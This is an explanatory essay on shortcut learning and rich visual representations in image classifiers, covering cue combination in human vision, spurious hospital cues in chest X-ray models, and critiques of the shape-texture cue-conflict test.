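# Learning richer visual representations: would it make machine learning generalise better and resist perturbation?

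## The argument and what "richer" can mean

Image recognition is the task of sorting photographs into categories such as cat, lorry or teapot. Since 2012 the usual tool for it has been the deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. These networks equal or beat people on many standard tests, but they also fail in ways that people rarely do. A network that recognises cows in a pasture may miss a cow on a beach, and an imperceptible change to a photograph may switch the network's answer from one animal to another.

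A popular explanation for why networks generalise poorly and are sensitive to perturbation is that they rely on a few properties of the training photographs that happen to be enough to get the labels right, while people can draw on outline, surface, colour, parts and surroundings. If so, getting networks to learn richer representations of images should reduce both failures. This argument contains at least four claims, and "richer" has at least three meanings.

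### From pixels to a decision

A digital photograph reaches a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the strength of red, green and blue. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Its output then feeds units in the next layer. Neuroscience inspired the design, but Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, advise readers not to take the word "neural" too literally, because the units leave out most of what real neurons do.

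By the second-to-last layer, the network has turned the image into a list of numbers, often a couple of thousand long, called the *representation*. A *feature* is a property of the image that the list encodes, such as stripes or a curved edge. The *last layer* then chooses a category. For each category, it multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the products, and it chooses the category with the highest total.

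A *cue* is any property of the image that carries information about the answer, whether or not a network encodes it. A network may fail to use a cue because its representation doesn't encode it or because its last layer gives it almost no weight. The second fault takes much less computation to fix, since only the last layer needs retraining.

The weights start random. During training the network receives a batch of labelled photographs and converts its scores into probabilities, and a formula called the loss measures how little probability went to the correct labels. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. ImageNet, the dataset behind much of this research, supplied 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories for the 2012 competition that made deep networks famous. Wichmann and Geirhos recount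 that the winning network, AlexNet, left the correct label out of its top five guesses on 16.4% of 50,000 new photographs, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. The best networks have since brought that error below 1%.

Training of this kind rewards only the probability the network gives to the correct label. Under the usual loss, cross-entropy, the upward push on the correct category's score equals one minus the probability it already has. If the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.6, the push is 0.4, but at 0.99 it is only 0.01. So if grass alone raises the probability to 0.99, the network gets very little reward for also detecting horns. Simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to rely on the simplest predictive features and neglect others, makes this worse.

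### Two ways to fail

Researchers usually test a network on images set aside at random from the same collection as the training images. In practice, the network may be used on images that differ from those it was trained on, a difference called a *distribution shift*. For example, a phone app trained to identify garden plants from photographs of sunny June flowerbeds might be used in November on wet stalks lit by a torch. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is a network's accuracy on images that differ systematically from its training images.

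An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, while a person sees no relevant difference. For example, a user trying to get a banned photograph past a website's automatic filter could compute which way to nudge each pixel, then move each by two or three brightness steps out of 256. The filter might then mistake the photograph for a teapot and allow it, though it would look the same to his friends. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a fixed small limit.

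Nobody chooses the November stalks to make the app fail, whereas the attacker searches for the most damaging change available. A remedy for one problem might not help with the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Shortcuts and the four premises

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the argument its usual form. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Its smallest example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The images could therefore be classified by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network, which had three fully connected layers, learned position. It did very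 well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between object and position.

It is a little unfair to say that the network got the task wrong, because people intended shape to be the answer and nothing in the training images marks it as such. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut. In natural photographs, the counterpart of position is a *spurious cue*, such as the grass under the cow, which predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

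Animals do this too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that navigated a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision.

Put as an argument about image networks, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Networks rely on an incomplete set of cues, or on spurious ones.
2. People use many cues.
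3. This difference causes the networks' failures.
4. Networks that learned more of the cues would fail less.

Experimenters can test premise 1 by changing one cue and holding the others fixed. For example, they can put a cow on a beach, or elephant skin on the outline of a cat, and see which cue the network's answer follows. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported an early result of this kind, finding that surface texture was as strong a cue for networks as shape. Experimenters can also train a model that has access only to the suspect cue. If it scores well, the dataset contains a shortcut, though a larger network trained on the same data may not use it.

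Testing premise 2 requires the same images and manipulations with human participants. The premise is also ambiguous, because "people use many cues" can mean that people combine several cues at once or that they use one at a time and switch when it is missing. *Color is Not Important for Object Recognition, Even with Low Vision* (Altinordu, Boynton and Fine, 2026) starts from the fact that people recognise things in black-and-white films very easily. That shows people can do without colour, but not that they combine it with other cues when they have it. Background also affects people. They respond faster to objects in their expected surroundings, according to the work that Geirhos and colleagues review, but losing that context reduces their accuracy much less than it reduces the accuracy of networks.

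Premise 3 is a causal claim, and it is the premise people most often take for granted. A comparison of many networks might show that those using narrower cues fail more, but such networks also differ in size, training data and much else. Better evidence would come from networks that differ only in the cues they use. Some theories also explain adversarial examples without reference to missing cues. Geirhos and colleagues claim only that shortcut learning explains adversarial examples "at least partly".

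The right evidence for premise 4 is an experiment that trains a network to learn additional cues while holding fixed the amount of data, the size of the network and preferably its accuracy on ordinary images. The experiment would then measure out-of-distribution accuracy and robust accuracy separately. Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because the additional cues may be just as spurious as the old ones. It does not need premise 2 either, because any benefit from extra cues would not depend on whether people use them. The human comparison is then only a sign that better recognition is possible.

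### Three meanings of "richer"

In one sense, a representation is richer when it encodes more of the cues that predict the answer. To measure this, researchers can freeze the network, train a new last layer to predict a property such as shape or colour, and test that layer's accuracy.

A representation can also be richer in the sense that it organises its cues as people organise theirs. DT Next's *Vision gap*, a newspaper reprint of an essay by researchers in visual perception, calls this goal representational alignment and illustrates it with a coffee mug. For someone packing a box, the mug's size matters most, while in a cupboard the mug belongs with the other drinkware. Training a network only to label images correctly doesn't specifically push it to place cats nearer to dogs than to elephants. Researchers can test for alignment with similarity judgements, or with what Wichmann and Geirhos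 call error consistency, which measures whether people and machines find the same individual images hard. On the essay's account, a better aligned system might still take a hairless cat for a tiger, though hardly for an elephant, so its mistakes would be more sensible but not necessarily fewer.

In the remaining sense, a richer representation encodes cues that are stable under change. There are two kinds of stability, and a cue can have one without the other. Grass that fills half the photograph is still visible after a few pixels are altered, but it doesn't help identify a cow on a beach. Other cues still predict the answer in new surroundings but are so faint that a tiny alteration erases them.

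A representation can easily be richer in one of these senses but not in another. In the star-and-moon task, a network that encoded position, size and shape would be the richest in the first sense, but its position and size cues would fail if someone moved or resized the objects. A network that encoded only shape would hold less information and be more stable. Photographs also contain fine patterns that predict the category well but that people can barely see, and Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial changes as modifications of these patterns. A network that learned more of them would have more predictive cues, resemble human vision less and probably be less robust.

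Human vision can also be poorer than a network's. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and networks to sort artificial figures made of coloured patches into five categories. The overall shape predicted the category perfectly, and so did a second cue, such as the colour of one segment or the position of one patch. Test images then contained both cues, only one, or two that conflicted. A statistical learner without prior preferences learned both cues, while people mostly learned shape. When the second cue was a patch's position, a segment's colour or the average patch size, the 25 participants in each experiment scored between 20% and 24% on images with that cue alone, where guessing gives 20%.

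Then the experimenters made shape less useful by including it in only 80% of the training images, while the other cue was in all of them. The participants still went by shape, and still guessed when they had only the better cue. The network, a standard convolutional one pretrained on ImageNet, switched almost entirely to the more predictive cue, even after earlier training meant to give it a preference for shape, and even when the experimenters froze every layer but the last. People divided only when the second cue was the colour of the whole figure. Some then relied on shape and the rest on colour, with little sign of anyone using both. When the two cues were equally predictive, 12 of 25 people went by shape, and when colour was the better cue, 7 of 25 did.

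Even with no consistent shape to learn, participants could not learn the segment's colour or the patch's position, and telling a new group which cue to look for did not help. Their failure therefore reflected more than a preference for shape. A network that copied these participants would use fewer cues than an ordinary one. However, the figures were unfamiliar and the training was short, whereas most people have known cats since infancy. So the result is strong evidence against premise 2 when people are learning new categories, but weaker evidence against it for familiar things.

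### How people combine cues

The best evidence that people combine cues comes from research on depth. The image on the retina is flat, so the visual system has to infer distance and slant from indirect cues. *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* (Landy, Maloney and colleagues, 1995) lists many of them: binocular disparity (the small difference between the two eyes' views), motion parallax (near things sweep past a moving viewer faster than far ones), the compression of texture on a receding surface, shading, highlights, blur, and one object covering another.

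Landy and colleagues point out that the visual system can't simply estimate depth from each cue separately and average the results, because the cues give different kinds of information. Parallax can give a distance in metres, texture gives only ratios of distances, and one object covering another shows only which is nearer. Before averaging, the visual system has to convert the cues to common units, a step Landy and colleagues call promotion. The weights also have to vary within a scene. In their example of a bowl of lemons on a table, texture is a good guide to depth on the lemons and the tabletop but a bad one in the table's reflection on the bowl. If one cue disagrees wildly with the rest, the visual system should discount it.

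How large should the weights be? Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004), in *Slant from texture and disparity cues*, define the reliability of a cue as one over the variance of the estimates it yields, r = 1/σ². If each estimate is right on average and the errors of the two cues are independent, the most precise weighted average gives each cue its share of the total reliability:

w₁ = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂),  w₂ = r₂ / (r₁ + r₂),  r_combined = r₁ + r₂

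Suppose two cues to the slant of a tabletop give estimates with standard deviations of 3 and 4 degrees. Their variances are 9 and 16, so their reliabilities are 1/9 and 1/16 and their weights are 16/25 = 0.64 and 9/25 = 0.36. If the first cue yields 30 degrees and the second 40, the combined estimate is 0.64 × 30 + 0.36 × 40 = 33.6 degrees. The combined variance is (9 × 16)/(9 + 16) = 5.76, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 degrees, compared with 3 for the better cue alone. A plain average would give 2.5 degrees, and this small difference makes the exact rule hard to confirm in experiments.

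Hillis and colleagues tested the rule on four observers, who judged the slant of simulated surfaces at three distances between 19 and 172 centimetres. They first measured how precisely each observer could judge slant from texture alone and from disparity alone, then used those measurements to predict the weights and precision when both cues were present. Texture becomes more informative as a surface slants more steeply, and disparity becomes less informative with distance. The observers' weights shifted accordingly, and with few exceptions their judgements were more precise with both cues than with either alone. By Hillis and colleagues' count, five earlier studies had checked the rule's quantitative predictions, and all found results close to them. In one of these studies, people judged the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel, and as the picture got noisier their judgements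 moved from the seen height towards the felt one. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, extra noise in the disparity cue lowered its weight at once in a group of 60 people, and in a group of 55 it did so even when the other cue was a sound they had only just learned to use.

This rule makes two assumptions that limit its use as a recipe for networks. The first is that the cues' errors are independent. Averaging two equally good cues cuts the standard deviation by 29% if their errors are independent, but by less than 3% if the errors correlate at 0.9, so extra cues that fail together add very little. The second is that each cue is right on average. In a collection of photographs where nearly every cow stands on grass, grass is a highly reliable cue by any measurement made on that collection, so the rule would give it a large weight. In effect, the rule prescribes a shortcut when the reliabilities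 are computed on unrepresentative photographs.

The depth experiments also concern a different task from object recognition. Size, slant and depth are quantities, so a viewer can average two estimates of the same slant, such as 30 and 40 degrees. A viewer cannot average fur with the outline of an ear unless the visual system first converts each into evidence for "cat", and the depth literature does not explain how it would do that. *Flexible integration of visual cues in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* reviews studies in which adults gain from combining texture and disparity but typically developing children under 12 do not. Ten-year-olds still recognise cats easily, so recognition may not depend on that gain.

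A few experiments come closer to recognition. Dobs, Ma and Reddy (2017), in *Near-optimal integration of facial form and motion*, had 22 people tell two animated faces apart by the form of the face, by the way it moved, or by both. A model that weighted each cue by its reliability described 15 of the 22 better than models that used only the best cue or took a plain average. On a stricter test, which used judgements made with one cue to predict those made with two, it did no better than the plain average. In Saarela and Landy (2015), *Integration trumps selection in object recognition*, people combined colour, texture and brightness almost optimally, but could not ignore a misleading dimension when the task required it. The objects were letters, and people asked to report the letter defined by brightness reported the one defined by texture just as often, according to the press release in Neuroscience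 News, *The Visual System Find it Hard to Focus on Just One Thing*. So people who combine cues make mistakes when one of them is wrong, as happens with a spurious cue.

People also differ in which cues they use. In *The relative contribution of color and material in object selection* (Radonjić, Cottaris and Brainard, 2019), 12 observers judged which of two blobs looked more like a third, and they varied widely in how much weight they gave to colour relative to material. In *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, participants recognised cars from certain parts and made little use of others of similar size. Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Adults can combine several cues, and do so very well for some judgements, but it is still uncertain how many they use to recognise an ordinary object.

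### Rival views

Some researchers think that training larger networks on far more varied images will be enough to stop them depending on accidental cues, although Geirhos and colleagues, writing in 2020, saw shortcuts persist in very large datasets. Others reverse premise 1 and argue that networks use too many features, including faint ones that no person would notice, and that removing some would make the networks less fragile. Still others think human vision is the wrong target. Geirhos and colleagues allow that this may be true in medicine and safety-critical work, where the aim may be to do better than people.

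## Spurious cues in medical and scientific imaging

Many of the best-documented failures outside the laboratory come from hospitals. Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are and in the scanners, settings and lettering that leave traces in their images. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore score well on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. None of these cases involved an attacker, so they are evidence about distribution shift, not adversarial examples.

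### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from its two training sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

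At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so about nine in ten positive images came from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The drop to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore a little misleading, because the network had never been better than that at telling sick from healthy patients within one hospital. Its score fell in Indiana because it could no longer use the hospital as a cue.

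To test whether the hospital cue did harm, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5% of patients at each source had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two sources but only 0.641 in Indiana. This is close to the evidence needed for premise 3, since only the usefulness of the hospital cue changed. However, Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, and the margins of error for the two Indiana scores overlap.

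The cue was easy to learn. Another network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but cropping these out would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

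Training a network for use in a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were in inverted black and white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

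A more extreme version of this problem appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. Several groups trained networks on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections perfectly predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and a large set of negative images from the NIH. They report that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained on the Spanish images, even though those positive and negative images came from one region.

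DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether the two collections defined the disease differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in patients with clear lungs. Counting only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap. According to Imaging Technology News, multiple hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research, and DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

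### Newer models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, often without diagnostic labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, repeated the COVID-19 exercise with one of these, PubMedCLIP, training only a classifier on top of its representation. Its accuracy, averaged over sick and healthy patients, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the mixed online collection its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. Two COVID-19 images had similar representations largely because both had text printed on them. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest this happens because models of this family learn by matching images to captions, and printed text helps with that.

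The evidence on chest drains is less clear. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so its presence shows that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They froze MedCLIP, a medical foundation model, trained new final layers on its representation, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But their drain labels were poor. Three of the five images they inspected had a drain that the label missed, and such errors mix the two groups and shrink any measured gap.

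Pedersen and colleagues still see signs of shortcut learning, partly because the model's confidence rose in its late layers, where small, localised cues had appeared in earlier experiments. This is weak evidence, since confidence also rose for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

Other kinds of model use similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested how a model that handles both images and text separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts the model used most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal X-rays. Every model it tested then changed its predictions for other diseases too. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Ark+, a foundation model, changed its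 predictions least, but adding a lung mass still raised them for all the other findings.

Accidental cues also affect factory inspection. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags a product as defective when its photograph differs too much from photographs of good ones. It missed 4% of defects at first, but 26% after they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removes pixel-level noise. The detector had been relying on fine detail that the new method smoothed away.

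Some networks generalise well, though. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six studies from 2022 to 2025. In one, a network that told COVID-19 from influenza on lung scans had an AUC of 0.91 on familiar data and 0.90 on unfamiliar data. The AUC of a commercial system for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91. In work by Haynes on COVID-19 X-rays, networks first trained on other chest X-rays lost less performance at outside sites than networks first trained on ImageNet, and they depended less on areas outside the lungs.

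### Infrared images of tumours

In the X-ray cases, the networks used cues that had nothing to do with the disease. A network can also learn a genuine cue and little else, as *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes in cancer pathology.

Pathologists usually look for tumours in tissue stained with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue or purple and most of the rest pink. An infrared microscope needs no dye. It measures how strongly each point in the tissue absorbs several wavelengths of infrared light, which depends on the proteins, fats and nucleic acids there. Oh and colleagues imaged 51 slices of prostate tissue from 14 patients at ten wavelengths, then stained and photographed the same slices. They cut both sets of images into 9,639 matching tiles and trained the same standard convolutional network from scratch on each set to decide whether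 a tile contained tumour.

On new patients, the network trained on stained images was right 83.9% of the time, and the one trained on infrared images 76.4%. Always answering "no tumour" would score about 69%. Oh and colleagues trained another network to turn infrared images into imitation stained ones, and a classifier trained on the imitations scored 83.2%. The conversion can't add facts about a particular slice that its infrared image lacks, so the infrared images contained most of what the stained ones did.

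To see which cues the networks used, the researchers measured how much the predictions changed when they altered the test images' colours (for infrared, the strength of each wavelength), blurred away the texture, or shuffled pieces of the tile to destroy shapes. For the infrared network, colour accounted for 79% of the total response, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. For the stained-image network, each cue accounted for more than 20%. They also averaged each tile down to a single point and retrained both networks. The stained-image network lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy, while the infrared one lost less than half a point. In effect, the infrared network classified tiles by their average chemistry, so it was bad at finding small tumours, which barely change the average.

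Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, and to the loss rewarding further cues less and less. The average infrared spectrum is easy to learn and by itself fits 82.6% of the training tiles, so the network gains little from learning how the tissue is arranged. In stained tissue, colour fits the labels badly, so the network has to learn more. To fit the remaining infrared tiles, the network learned spatial patterns that raised its accuracy on the training patients by about five points but did not improve it on new ones. When Oh and colleagues trained networks on one wavelength at a time, those with the more informative wavelengths relied less on fine detail, a correlation that fits their explanation. They also tested whether ten channels are too many to learn from, but compressing them to three lowered accuracy to between 68.5% and 74.3%.

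Oh and colleagues then tried 19 general-purpose remedies, including newer network designs and several methods for discouraging shortcuts, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 4.0 points. The best remedy reached 80.4% by training a second network that gave extra weight to the tiles the first had got wrong. Several of the others suppress colour and similar simple cues, which is a poor idea here because the infrared "colour" carries some of the information needed for the right answer.

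A more specific remedy scored higher. One network processed the infrared tile, another processed the imitation stained tile, and a shared last layer used both representations. This reached 84.7%, a gain from encoding more cues, the first sense of "richer". But the margin of error is more than five points, so the result isn't clearly better than using the stained images alone. The method also needs matching pairs of images to train the conversion, which many fields don't have.

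The study also has only 14 patients, and all the labels came from stained images, which may favour the network trained on them. Oh and colleagues also point to work by O'Leary and colleagues in which spatial detail did help infrared networks. The labels in that work were for individual pixels, so a network had much less room to succeed by using average colour.

### How researchers find the cue

Testing at an outside site is the simplest way to look for spurious cues, since it doesn't require knowing what the cue might be. But the results can mislead. Accuracy may fall because the outside patients are less ill or their doctors label differently, or it may hold up because the spurious cue is present at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, so some of the performance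 that survived in Spain may also have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs might do well in many hospitals but miss a collapsed lung in the emergency department, before anyone has inserted a drain.

Erasing or swapping a suspected cue gives more direct evidence, because everything else in the image stays the same. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the change was not just a result of pasting in a patch. But the researcher must already suspect the cue and be able to isolate it. Also, when almost every part of an image identifies its hospital, erasing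 one marker tests only one of many cues. An image generator can make subtler changes, but it may alter more than the researcher intended. For example, if two diseases often appeared together in its training images, it might add both when the researcher wanted only one.

Attribution maps score each pixel by its contribution to the network's answer, and researchers view the scores as a heat map. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the markers, the image edges and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs, which is how they knew what to swap. A map shows where a cue is but not what it is. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network detected disease, or only that one hospital's images are sharper. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found cues of this kind, sharpness and contrast, in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset. It tested whether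 networks built to detect only one such property could tell the positive images from the negative ones. Three datasets curated by medical professionals passed, though only for the properties that the detectors covered.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tries to remove the need to suspect a particular spurious cue in advance. An AI agent examines the features inside a network that detects collapsed lungs and picks out those that are not themselves evidence of the disease. The result therefore depends on the agent's medical judgement.

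### Missing or ignored

These cases show that networks rely on spurious cues in practice and that this can reduce accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about whether richer representations would help, because swapping a marker changes the final answer both when the representation lacks the right cue and when it contains the cue but the last layer ignores it.

Kauffmann and colleagues' work on ordinary photographs shows how easily the two faults can be confused. Their maps indicated that several foundation models treated photographs of fish as similar because of the people holding them, and did not respond to the fish. But classifiers trained on the representations from two of these models sorted photographs into 16 kinds of fish with 82% and 83% accuracy, and with 79% and 76% when the test included only photographs with people, balanced across the kinds. So the representations must have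 encoded a good deal about the fish. The infrared study is better evidence for a missing cue, since its network changed so little when the spatial detail disappeared, but Oh and colleagues did not check whether a new last layer could recover that detail from the frozen representation.

It is also uncertain whether seeing more like a person would have helped. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence*, a network flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that the original radiologist had marked as normal, from patients whose COVID-19 was confirmed by laboratory tests. Most of the radiologists in the study missed the signs too. Either the network found real signs that people can't see, in which case copying human vision would have made it worse, or it used another accidental cue. These 17 detections don't show which. Similarly, about 6% of the prostate samples were classified correctly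 only by the infrared network.

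## Tests of what people and networks recognise objects by

In the hospital cases, researchers identified the cue a network was using but rarely tested people on the same altered images. Other experiments show people and networks the same pictures. Some contain two cues that point to different answers, some lack one cue, and some show all the pieces of an object in the wrong places.

### The cue-conflict test

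The best-known of these experiments sets an object's shape against its surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested recognition with some cues removed. They showed people and four convolutional networks 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and both recognised almost all of them, in colour or in grey. When the researchers reduced the objects to black silhouettes or edge lines, the networks' accuracy fell much further than people's. However, the networks had not been trained on silhouettes or line drawings, so their mistakes might reflect distribution shift rather than dependence on texture.

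So the researchers made pictures that look more like photographs but combine conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which relies on a network already trained to recognise images. Software adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the network's responses to it match its responses to the cat photograph at each position. It also matches the overall statistics of those responses, regardless of position, to those for the elephant skin. The result has the cat's layout and the elephant's surface.

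The objects and textures came from 16 categories, including cats, bottles, clocks and lorries. Some of these, such as bottles, have no distinctive surface, so a picture filled with many of the objects served as the texture. The researchers used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations of 160 objects and 48 textures, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded from the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. They also replaced any source picture that any of the four networks misclassified, so every network had recognised each object and texture on its own.

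Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second (300 milliseconds in the paper's main text, 200 in its appendix). A burst of visual noise followed, to cut short any further processing, and they then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions were neutral and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The test then scores each person or network by its shape bias:

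shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. Answers that match neither, such as "clock", are excluded from the calculation.

People given neutral instructions scored 95.9% for shape bias. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Another ten people, told to ignore the shapes and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. Ten more, told to go by shape, answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. People therefore seem to go by shape by default, and they find it very hard to stop.

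The networks' low scores came more from their training images than from their design. The same ResNet-50 scored 81% after training on a version of ImageNet in which the texture of every photograph had been replaced with the style of a random painting. Networks can classify most ordinary ImageNet photographs from small details, so training on them does little to make networks learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified ResNet-50 that can only examine patches up to 33 pixels wide and cannot relate one patch to another. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. With patches of 9 pixels, the figure was 70.0%.

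The exact scores depend on how the pictures are made, though. In a control experiment with 32 people, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of another object. People still went by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

### Objections to the pictures and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test was biased towards its result in three ways. First, the textures included colours and pieces of outline, such as chair legs in a picture filled with chairs. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, and a convolutional network adds up evidence over all positions, so it received more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards matching outlines,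 especially when they were unsure.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can see both cues in these pictures. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

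In one of the original controls, people who kept answering with the shape after being told to report the texture may have been unable to ignore the shape, or they may have been unable to tell what the texture was. A separate group of five people had recognised almost all of the plain texture pictures, so the style transfer probably made the textures harder to identify. The human score of 95.9% may therefore exaggerate how strongly people prefer shape when both cues are clear.

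Kim and colleagues also object to the formula for shape bias. Suppose a network recognises the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. A network that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it has become worse at recognising texture. So a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the network has a richer representation, one that encodes more cues, and may mean it has a poorer one.

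A network's apparent shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. If a network's top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, but the test only permits cat and dog, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues ran a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the original pictures. With all their usual categories available, the networks named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, these figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case, which suggests a strong bias towards texture, and 40% in the second, which suggests only a mild one.

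### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used a simpler test than cue conflict, measuring how much accuracy a person or network loses when one cue is weakened. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of nine pieces and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the curve of an ear, they did the same with 36 pieces. They smoothed away fine surface detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and they removed colour by converting the photograph to grey.

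Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose their answers from an alphabetical list of words, which avoids the problem with the icons, or could click "not clear". The table shows the accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. The CLIP network is also a vision transformer, but it learned by matching images to captions.

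| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

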